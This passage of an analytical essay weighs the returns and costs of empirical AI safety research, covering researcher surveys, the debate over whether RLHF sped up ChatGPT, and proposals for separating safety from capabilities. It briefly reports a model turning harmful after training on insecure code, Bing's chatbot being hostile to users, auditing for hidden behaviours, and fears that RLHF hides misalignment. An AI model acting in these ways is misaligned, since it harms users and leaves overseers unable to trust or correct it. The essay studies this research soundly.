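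This could help with Wentworth's complaint if it frees researchers to work on harder problems, but only if they know how to find those problems and can tell whether an AI system's answer is relevant. Thousands of experiments can succeed while addressing the wrong question. Fellows get limited practice at these skills when a mentor has already chosen the question, as usually happens at MATS and Anthropic. A programme that expected AI to take over the experiments would have its fellows choose a problem themselves, defend it to people who think it is the wrong one, and check a year later who was right.

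## Did empirical work make safety respectable in machine learning?

A researcher who takes on a harder problem still needs colleagues, reviewers and employers who think it is worth studying. Hendrycks expected interesting technical problems to persuade those people where philosophical arguments had not, and the case for legitimacy largely depends on whether he was right.

Machine learning researchers seem to take safety more seriously than they did ten years ago. In 2016, about half of those who answered a large survey wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. By the end of 2024 the share was almost three-quarters, and most of the rise had come before ChatGPT. Given that timing, experimental safety research could have helped, but nobody has shown that it did. Support for safety research has spread much further than serious worry about superintelligence.

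### An awkward question

Opinion on AI risk was divided well before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 and described the survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). At the time, some people worried that superintelligent AI might arrive within a few decades and bring serious risks, while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction.

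An academic AI researcher gives a more personal account in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). Less than ten years earlier, somebody had sat down next to the researcher and immediately asked when the intelligence explosion would happen, meaning a burst of very fast progress in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. The researcher found this comically forward. Academics were wary of such talk because of the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising, and they had learned to prefer rigorous current results to predictions.

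If this is right, many researchers objected more to speculation than to the idea of danger, and Amodei and colleagues chose a sensible approach, since researchers can run experiments on reward hacking without predicting the future. But the same academic also says speculation is less of an obstacle now because AI systems can already do so much that people don't need to speculate. In that case, the sceptics might have changed their minds without any safety experiments.

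The early response to *Concrete Problems* is weak evidence of whether it persuaded sceptics. DeepMind turned several of the paper's problems into the Gridworlds games the following year, and OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019. But both companies already employed people who worried about advanced AI, and OpenAI staff had helped to write the paper. It did benefit sympathetic researchers by giving them something to work on.

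Five years later, Hendrycks was still trying to get around the stigma by avoiding the term "AGI" in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, so he evidently thought the 2016 paper had not removed that stigma.

### Four surveys

The best evidence about opinion comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, the latest reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026). The final column shows how many respondents wanted society to prioritise safety research more or much more than it did at the time.

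| Edition | When researchers answered | Respondents | Wanted more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 352 | 49% |
| 2022 | June to August 2022 | 738 | 69% |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | about 70% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 72% |

DailyAI quotes a January 2024 comment from AI Impacts that the share choosing "much more" had also risen a lot since 2016, so the change wasn't limited to people moving from indifference to mild approval.

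The 2022 edition of the AI Impacts survey covered authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023, AI Impacts added three other conferences and a journal, which could have changed the results by bringing in a different kind of researcher. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the newly included authors had much the same opinions as the others.

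The question's broad wording matters more. AI Impacts asks about research aimed at minimising the risks of AI systems, so a respondent who has never thought about superintelligence could want more such research because of deepfakes or biased hiring software.

The question is also relative to whatever society is doing at the time. McAleese estimated that technical safety research doubled between 2022 and 2025. If respondents knew this, a steady 70% would mean that they wanted more and more of it in absolute terms. Most of them probably have only a vague idea of how many safety researchers there are, so the steady 70% is weak evidence that they did.

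### The nine-tenths who didn't answer

AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses for the 2024 edition of its survey and received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Excluding people invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents.

The response rate had been 15% in 2023, and readers objected even to that. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI were less likely to open the survey, and would have given different answers if they had. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If 72% of a responding tenth want more safety research, and *x* is the share of everyone else who do, then a majority of the whole group wants it only if

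0.1 × 72% + 0.9 × *x* > 50%

This requires *x* to be above about 48%, so there would still be a majority if the people who didn't answer were somewhat less keen than those who did, but not if they were much less keen.

Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but they could compare only known characteristics, which didn't include the opinions of people who never replied.

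The bias might also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Such researchers might take the dangers of powerful AI more seriously, or be more inclined to think it will turn out well. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because the companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

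*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers, so a survey made up mostly of academics could understate concern in the field as a whole.

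Changes between editions of the survey are more reliable than the level in any one edition, provided the bias stays roughly constant. The rise of 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2022 is far too large to be chance. The rise of about 2 points between 2023 and 2024 could be chance, and the fall in the response rate alone could also have produced it.

### Getting past the reviewers

Publication can also be a sign of respect, and safety work passed the field's ordinary peer review early on. The RLHF papers of 2017, 2020 and 2022 all appeared at NeurIPS.

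But a reviewer could accept all three papers without caring about alignment, since a robot that does backflips or a model that writes better summaries is impressive in itself. The papers gave safety researchers a respectable place to publish, and perhaps a better reputation, but reviewers were judging methods that worked.

Research on emergent misalignment is a better test, because it would have little point if nobody cared about misaligned AI. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then sometimes gave harmful advice or wrote that AI should enslave humans. *Nature*, which publishes research from every branch of science, published a paper on this work in January 2026.

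The vocabulary of machine learning papers has changed too. The ICML 2026 website lists *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, whose abstract opens by calling alignment auditing a key challenge for the safe deployment of advanced models. Hendrycks was much more guarded in 2021.

The paper tested two methods on AuditBench. One compares a model's weights before and after the training that instilled the behaviour. It breaks the difference into separate directions and keeps only the largest, to try to isolate what the training added. The method did much better than earlier ones on models that learned from documents, but hardly improved on the baseline for those that learned from example conversations.

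The listing doesn't show whether the paper appeared at the main conference or one of its workshops. Acceptance at a workshop is much weaker evidence of legitimacy, because the organisers of an alignment workshop already think the subject is worthwhile. Even a busy programme of safety workshops could reflect the interest of a few hundred enthusiasts who meet every year, rather than acceptance by the wider field.

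Counting papers has similar problems. In a hypothetical case where the number of safety papers at a conference grew tenfold while the total grew fivefold, safety's share would only double. The count would also depend on whether it included RLHF, which many product teams now use without thinking of it as safety research. And safety's reputation could improve while its share of the field shrank, if capabilities research grew faster.

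### Twenty-eight readers

Hendrycks's theory predicts that machine learning researchers will respond better to technical work than to alignment philosophy. Vael Gates tested something close to this in a small 2022 pilot study with Collin Burns. They chose authors at random from three leading 2021 conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and asked them to read several introductions to AI safety and rate how much they liked and agreed with each one.

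The participants preferred texts aimed at a machine learning audience, which were mostly by machine learning researchers and tended to be more technical and less philosophical. Hendrycks would have expected this, but only 28 people took part. If 18 of 28 people prefer one text, the result is 64% with a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Gates and Burns had also deliberately chosen mostly short texts and texts for machine learning researchers, so they had fewer examples of other kinds.

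These readers might also have liked a technical argument about systems that don't exist yet, even if it reported no experiments. The study therefore supports writing for machine learning researchers in their own language more than it supports doing tractable research.

One reader pointed out that the two texts most direct about existential risk, by Cotra and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, may have been among the unpopular ones. That would be a difficulty for anyone who wants to spread concern about catastrophic risk, because a gentler introduction might persuade more people but then lead them to work on less relevant problems. Length may also explain some of the ratings, since Carlsmith's report takes at least an hour to read and some participants may not have finished it.

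Gates had more success by talking to people. In a separate project, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about advanced AI and its risks, and contacted them again five or six months later. At that point, 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Some may have exaggerated to be polite, and an effect on someone's beliefs isn't the same as agreement. But the result suggests that an hour's conversation can have some of the influence that supporters of tractable research expect from years of experiments.

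### Support rose before the warnings did

The obvious alternative explanation is that ChatGPT or famous researchers made safety respectable. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, left Google and began warning about the dangers of AI. Later that month he and Yoshua Bengio, with whom he had shared the Turing Award, signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

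AI Impacts finished its 2022 survey on August 3 of that year, so 20 of the 23 points by which support for safety research rose between 2016 and 2024 came before any of these events. In 2019, before OpenAI released GPT-3, a strong majority of machine learning researchers already wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

The next edition came after ChatGPT, Hinton's departure and two widely publicised open letters about AI safety, so it is a fairly good guide to how such events affect opinion. They seem to have changed forecasts considerably. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year by which respondents gave this a 50% chance barely moved between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060), but by October 2023 it was 2047.

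Support for safety research rose by about one point over the same period. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, also changed little. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* puts it at 5% in both 2016 and 2022. In 2023 it was 5% on three of four differently worded questions and 10% on the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

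So something else raised support before 2022. Experimental safety research is a reasonable candidate, since the first RLHF systems, the Gridworlds games and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* all appeared in this period. But language models also became much better in those six years, and people argued publicly about biased algorithms, which the survey's broad definition would count as a safety problem. Machine learning also grew quickly, so many of the 2022 respondents had probably not been in the field in 2016, and support could have risen through recruitment without anyone changing their mind.

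Researchers had become much keener on safety research, but another set of answers suggests that they weren't becoming convinced of the older arguments. AI Impacts described the argument for an intelligence explosion, one of the main reasons for worrying about superintelligence, and asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The median answer was an even chance in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

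One would expect this if Hendrycks's strategy had worked and good problems had attracted people uninterested in philosophy, but also if people were mostly thinking about discrimination or misinformation. A survey asking which safety papers people had read and which risks they had in mind could help separate these explanations. Even then, people might have read safety papers because they already approved of safety research.

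### What changed Bengio's mind?

The best-known converts say instead that AI advanced sooner than they expected. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Bengio saying this. He had thought advanced AI was decades or centuries away, and now thinks it might take only a few years. Hinton gave much the same reason when he left Google, saying he had believed such systems were at least 30 to 50 years away but no longer did.

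Neither of them credits an experiment on reward hacking, and neither does the academic who remembers being asked about the intelligence explosion. The people in Coefficient's career survey don't either, and mostly named groups, advisers and arguments. This seriously weakens the claim that tractable research made safety respectable by persuading people directly.

Bengio's and Hinton's accounts of what alarmed them aren't decisive, because people remember a shock better than a gradual change in what their colleagues consider normal. The two are also unusual, since a senior researcher can change subject at 60 or 75 and still find an audience, whereas a doctoral student needs a supervisor who will approve the topic and a conference that will publish the result. Existing safety research may matter more to the student than to Bengio, even if a new chatbot alarmed them both.

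The two explanations also overlap, because more capable systems gave safety researchers better evidence to offer, but researchers still had to do the experiments. Betley and colleagues, for example, needed a model that could write code and hold a conversation before they could discover that training it on code affected its conversation. If safety would have become respectable anyway once AI systems were good enough, the research may have brought this forward by some years. That would still be a return, but a smaller one than its supporters might claim.

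Statements by famous people may have made it easier to voice concerns about the most severe risks from AI, an effect that a survey doesn't measure. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center explained that people could find it hard to voice such concerns, and that it meant the statement to overcome this.

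People can worry about something for years without mentioning it at work. In 2016, while speakers at the White House symposia were insisting on short-term issues, the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey already put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI at 5%. Reading the 2023 statement might not have changed a researcher's survey answer, but it might have made them feel freer to share that answer with a colleague. That would be a large gain in legitimacy, but little of it would have come directly from experiments.

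Hendrycks helps connect the two approaches because he directs the Center for AI Safety. In 2021 he played down existential risk, and in 2023 he asked many of the same kind of people to sign a one-sentence statement about extinction. The technical work may have prepared them for it, although ChatGPT had also been released in between.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, writes that the question of extinction has moved from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate. This is accurate about how often people discuss the question, but mainstream researchers still disagree about the answer.

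### Which kind of safety?

Respondents to AI Impacts' survey worry most about what other people will do with AI. In the 2024 edition, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70% were as concerned about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and about authoritarian governments using it to control their populations. Only 46% were as concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals, the scenario closest to Wentworth's worry.

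Of the respondents, 72% wanted more safety research and 54% weren't seriously concerned about powerful AI with bad goals. If both figures describe the same group of people, at least 26% wanted more safety research without being seriously concerned about that risk. These respondents may think safety research should be about misinformation or robustness.

Many of them still take the risk of catastrophe seriously. In 2024, 51% put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The median answer to the most general version of the question was 10%, up from 5% the year before.

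Opinion probably changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once half of them choose 10% or more. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had found that 38% to 51% of respondents chose 10% or more, depending on the wording. A fairly modest change of opinion could have pushed the share past half on this question.

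Optimists can also take the risk seriously. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought human-level AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, and almost half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

Researchers seem much less concerned about extinction when a survey doesn't raise it first. Portfolio cites another study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry mostly about something more immediate. But the 3% is probably the better guide to what researchers would work on if funders and reviewers left the choice to them.

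More recent results point in the same direction but are less reliable. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a survey that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. About 64% of respondents found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Almost 40% wanted to slow down development of the most advanced systems. Most of them still saw the main dangers in how people might use AI. The survey had only 103 respondents and ran while AI risk was constantly in the news.

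Some researchers reject the concern altogether. Kauk notes that individual estimates in the AI Impacts data range from 0% to 100%, and 7.8% of Cybernews's respondents said that the self-improvement scenario wasn't at all plausible. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has had access to the same experiments and chatbots as they have, but he has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival.

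Others accept that AI is dangerous but think talk of future catastrophe distracts governments from problems the public already cares about. A researcher with this view could publish on robustness, review safety papers favourably and tell AI Impacts that society should fund much more of this work. Hendrycks would count that as a success. But this kind of support does much less for someone with an unfamiliar idea for overseeing a superintelligence, since reviewers may still want to see it working on a current model first.

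## What did these returns cost?

Reviewers may have learned from successful experiments to expect every new idea to work on a current model. Critics also say that tractable research has brought dangerous AI closer and broadened the word "safety" to include ordinary product improvements.

The complaint about speed led to a long public argument over RLHF. Christiano posted *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, and wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that he was very confused by this, because RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's valuation and setting off a race between Google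 and Microsoft, and he credited most of that effect to RLHF.

### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

Christiano thought other things mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to the public instead of supplying developers with a tool, and had made it easy for anyone to try. Most people also hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, and he expected them to notice by GPT-4's release at the latest. He thought a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have caused much the same excitement.

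Two of OpenAI's earlier models allow a rough comparison. OpenAI apparently trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Another commenter had found the older model unimpressive in conversation and, on the day ChatGPT came out, thought it was much better. Neither impression isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model. The older model had also learned from human ratings, so the comparison could only show what reinforcement learning added to those ratings.

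Habryka's better example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney. It was hostile to some users, and an outside commentator guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that RLHF was what made a chatbot good enough to sell. Another participant blamed poor training, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not. Habryka offered to bet that even with more imitation training, Sydney's failures would be far worse than ChatGPT's.

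One commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but does more to prevent bad ones. That would explain why both sides found evidence for their view. It would also support Habryka's view on the commercial question, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot has to worry about its worst answers.

Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about whether somebody else would soon have developed RLHF. Habryka pointed out that no company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, a gap of more than two years. He left out Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano answered that the method hadn't yet mattered commercially, and that others would have adopted it once it did. He thought John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT and would have found this method or something equally good without Christiano's help.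 Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* also credits Schulman with leading the creation of ChatGPT. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have avoided RLHF if Christiano had warned him that it would speed up commercial AI.

Habryka wanted to see an RLHF team that had arisen independently of Christiano. Many companies now use RLHF, but they adopted it after ChatGPT had shown what the method could do, so we can't tell from them how long adoption would have taken otherwise.

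### How much time did it cost?

Christiano had called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5% in total AI investment. Habryka guessed that the total for 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, counting spending inside companies such as Google. He thought this could vary by about half from year to year, and that products accounted for about half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would need to account for 8% to 20% of that product-driven variation to have added $10 billion in investment.

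They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive. Christiano's lowest estimate also measures something different from the others.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT, including its effect on competition | 8 to 16 weeks |

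Christiano called his estimate of a few days a wild guess. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI in those years, but not among the top 10. His estimate isn't directly comparable with Habryka's 16 weeks, because it covers one researcher's work and Habryka's covers a product launch.

Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, not for RLHF alone. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would make its share at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have made a similar impression without RLHF, so his estimate for RLHF would be well below the 1 to 4 weeks he gave for ChatGPT.

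Habryka's figure is higher partly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, and would therefore do perhaps three to five times as much harm per dollar. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. Besides the lost weeks, he worried about the number of competitors, because he considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the existing AGI companies and expected their rivalry to make regulation harder. Another commenter thought big companies might welcome regulation that their smaller competitors couldn't afford.

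How much a lost week matters depends on how much useful safety work would have been done in it. If ChatGPT made the public notice AI a week early and everything afterwards took as long as it would have anyway, the lost week came from a period when few people were working on safety. Christiano uses this argument to play down the harm from his early work. But if the extra money makes later research faster, the lost weeks come from the end of the timeline, when he expects people to do most of the effective safety work because they can study systems that are close to dangerous. With the 600 technical researchers in McAleese's estimate, losing 4 weeks would mean losing about 46 researcher-years of work, and losing 16 weeks about 185. The field may be much larger by then, which would make the loss larger too.

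Christiano thinks the world later regains most of the time lost when RLHF sped up AI. Without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer, then rush to invest once they noticed. He would rather the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because that would leave less room for a sudden jump in spending. This argument is plausible but hard to check, and people could use it to excuse almost any acceleration. The commercial rush after ChatGPT also shows that an early surprise doesn't necessarily lead to steady growth.

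### The safety team that scaled up GPT

Christiano told Habryka that a better argument against safety researchers was that some of them had helped to train large language models. The people involved agree about the facts. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* states that several of the company's founders developed scaling laws in 2019, while at OpenAI. These laws predict how much a model will improve with more computing power and data. Partly because of them, the same team led the training of GPT-3. Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group had been among the first to believe that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that they also thought scale alone wasn't enough.

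Anthropic's founders have said that they scaled up models partly for safety research, which makes it hard to argue that training GPT-3 was capabilities research and that its costs belong elsewhere. In a conversation that Anthropic published, Amodei called RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because earlier models weren't clever enough for it to work. Chris Olah added that the scaling work was partly a project of the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI, which thought that forecasting AI trends would help people take both the team and safety seriously.

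The founders say they built GPT-3 partly to make a safety tool work and studied scaling partly to gain legitimacy. If this is right, two of the indirect returns helped motivate one of the most important capabilities advances of the period.

They were looking back several years later, from a company whose strategy depends on combining safety with scale, and "the whole reason" sounds like an exaggeration. Ilya Sutskever and others at OpenAI also wanted larger models, and might have trained something like GPT-3 at about the same time. Neither Christiano nor Habryka estimates how much time was lost because of GPT-3. But Habryka thought it had increased investment more than ChatGPT did, so by his reckoning the loss was presumably more than 8 to 16 weeks.

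Christiano responds by distinguishing research that happens to make AI more useful from deliberate attempts to make it more capable. He thinks safety researchers should study existing models and prepare for better ones, because most of the work that depends on better models can be done once they arrive. He had to wait for better models himself after his 2017 language prototype.

### A rule against helping

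Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside proposed a stricter rule in 2022. They wanted safety researchers to avoid work that also advances general capabilities, such as reasoning, planning or efficient training, and to measure whether they had succeeded.

They gave an example from image recognition. Models that classify ordinary images more accurately also tend to be better at anomaly detection, which means noticing images unlike the ones they learned from. If that trend continued, even a classifier that made no mistakes would rank an unusual image above a normal one only about 88% of the time. A researcher can therefore improve an anomaly score just by building a better classifier, but Hendrycks and Woodside wanted methods that beat the trend. In effect, they proposed judging a method by

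safety gain = measured safety score − score the trend predicts for a model of the same general ability

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new method raises a model's safety score from 70 to 80 but also makes the model more capable. If the trend predicts a score of 79 at its new capability level, the safety gain is only 1 point. *Safetywashing* is based on the same idea.

RLHF does badly under this rule because people prefer smarter models, especially when rating usefulness. Hendrycks and Woodside recommended teaching systems ethical principles instead, expecting this to reveal less about how to do other tasks. But scores on the ETHICS benchmark were later found to correlate closely with general ability. This shows how hard it can be to tell whether a project satisfies the rule, though it doesn't show that teaching ethics makes models more capable.

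Christiano rejected the rule in an exchange with Hendrycks, arguing that almost any successful safety work makes AI more valuable. For example, a company such as Google can't use a chatbot that confidently says false things, so progress on honesty also has commercial value. Hendrycks replied that being more valuable isn't the same as being more capable in general, and that his rule covered only general capability.

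Christiano preferred to subtract the harm from the benefit:

value = *S* − *X* × *A*

Here *S* is progress on safety, *A* is how much the work speeds up AI, and *X* is how much safety progress it would take to make up for one unit of acceleration. He thought a project with 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration was better than one with 1 unit of safety and no acceleration. That is true if 10 − *X* is greater than 1, which means *X* is below 9. He expected that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, they would speed up AI progress by less than 1%, because they wouldn't be trying to.

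One commenter replied that safety researchers aren't typical, because they may think more about what AGI would look like. The commenter saw RLHF as a safety researchers' idea that had helped capabilities, and expected interpretability to inspire better network designs. Christiano thought clever ideas mattered much less than the willingness to spend money on larger models. That supports his low estimate for most safety research, but it makes GPT-3 look worse.

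Subtraction is the better principle, since it would be foolish to give up a large gain in safety to avoid a tiny speed-up. But nobody has measured *X*, and the people estimating *A* usually want to do the research. Requiring them to report effects on capability is useful even to someone who wouldn't reject every project with such effects.

### When is a better product a safer one?

The scaling team is also the clearest case of the word "safety" becoming misleading. Anyone who measured OpenAI's effort on safety by counting its safety team would have included people who were making GPT-3 possible. InstructGPT and the safety benchmarks that mostly track general ability are milder cases. Ouyang and colleagues presented InstructGPT as alignment research, and it did make models more truthful, but much of what their contractors rewarded was following instructions well, which any software company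 would want.

Habryka complained in October 2022 that much alignment research was suspiciously hard to tell apart from capabilities research. He suspected that researchers used both labels because it won them more support. He also thought a substantial fraction of them were mainly trying to make alignment look legitimate. In his view, this had damaged the field's discussions, because people argued about the side effects of research instead of whether it had found anything true and useful.

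This is a serious objection to defending research by its indirect returns, since anyone who does so invites that kind of argument. But Habryka was reporting an impression, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a researcher wants respect for the field, an answer to the question, or both, as many probably do.

A misleading word can do harm if it persuades people that the problem is nearly solved. Habryka feared that RLHF would make misaligned systems look aligned. Some optimists have cited RLHF's success as evidence that alignment research is keeping up with capabilities, and one found it hard to imagine GPT-4 being substantially more aligned than it was. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* replies to this kind of optimism.

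Christiano doubts that leaving the visible faults in place would help. If companies couldn't use RLHF, he expects they would hide the same faults with cruder methods instead of looking for a deeper solution. Researchers can still train models without RLHF to study the faults. He defends useful research because real progress usually involves solving problems people already have. He says avoiding such research in order to slow AI down is like lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that people will resent taxes more. He also complains that people in AI safety now call anything that makes AI more valuable "capabilities", which makes the word misleading.

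Safety and usefulness overlap, and work on capabilities sometimes benefits safety. Researchers once had no idea how to teach a machine human values. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former Redwood Research researcher, told Transformer that models now understand human values "fairly innately" after training on human text. Companies adopted that training mostly to make models more capable, but Anthropic builds on the resulting understanding when it trains Claude to follow a written constitution. However, a model can understand what people value without caring about it, so this overlap doesn't address the failure that worries Wentworth.

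As a practical remedy, Hendrycks and Woodside suggest splitting a broad goal into parts. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. A model becomes more accurate by learning more about the world, which they count as a capability. It becomes more honest by reporting what it already believes, which they count as safety. A company that reported the three separately could still advertise a more truthful model, but readers would know whether the model had become more honest or just better informed.

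### Eight people in agent foundations

The remaining complaint is that tractable work has displaced theory. The table in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists three active groups under agent foundations: Dovetail Research (five people), CORAL (two) and Orthogonal (one). Together they have 8 of about 600 technical researchers, or 1.3%, while interpretability groups have about 120.

The category is narrower than theory as a whole. McAleese lists the Alignment Research Center's four people separately as theoretical researchers, for example, and a theorist at a university or a large company would probably appear under another category. The total is only eight, so an error of one person makes a noticeable difference.

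A small share also doesn't show that experimental work pushed theorists out. If groups have always had their present staff, as McAleese assumes, agent foundations had 12 of about 110 researchers in 2017, or 11%. Its share has since fallen by almost nine-tenths, mostly because the rest of the field grew, while its staff has fallen only from 12 to 8. Dovetail and Orthogonal both started after 2020, while experimental work was growing fast, and added six people between them. The staff total fell because MIRI, which McAleese lists with ten people, closed its technical programme in 2024 and now appears under advocacy in his other table.

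MIRI's leaders turned to persuading governments and the public because they had come to doubt that any alignment research would succeed in time, not because they had lost funds or staff to experimenters. Christiano's career doesn't show experiments drawing people away from theory either, since he left OpenAI in 2021 to return to theory after several years of experiments. The table has no information on money. Dewey funded some of MIRI's work because he thought others would neglect it, which is some evidence against experiments displacing theory, but he was only one funder, and this was before most of the growth. AI researchers' lack of support for MIRI's work at the time also suggests that theory was unpopular before large language models gave experimenters so much to do.

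Habryka offers some evidence on the other side. In 2022 he described a growing sense that people needed advanced machine learning skills before they felt allowed to contribute to alignment, and said that his community was adopting the machine learning field's ideas about status. He admitted that he might just dislike his surroundings becoming more professional. This kind of pressure wouldn't appear in a list of organisations, because it would affect people who never joined one. Detecting it would require asking researchers who left theory, or decided against it, what put them off, and comparing how often funders rejected theoretical and experimental proposals of similar quality.

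Displacement could matter even if it were rare. Most of the engineers Cotra hoped to recruit would never have worked on agent foundations. But if 1 in 50 of the other 600 or so technical researchers would otherwise have done so, that would be about 12 people, more than the area has now. Whether this would be a loss depends on the value of the theory. Hendrycks and Woodside thought that research that starts from an imagined superintelligence gets too little feedback to show whether it is making progress, and does little to improve the habits of the people who will build powerful AI.

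Theory may have suffered more from a shortage of time than from competition for people. An experimenter can get a result from this year's models, but a theorist may need many years to produce anything that can be applied. If safety researchers helped bring powerful AI closer, they made long theoretical projects less worthwhile, even for people with the money and inclination to pursue them.
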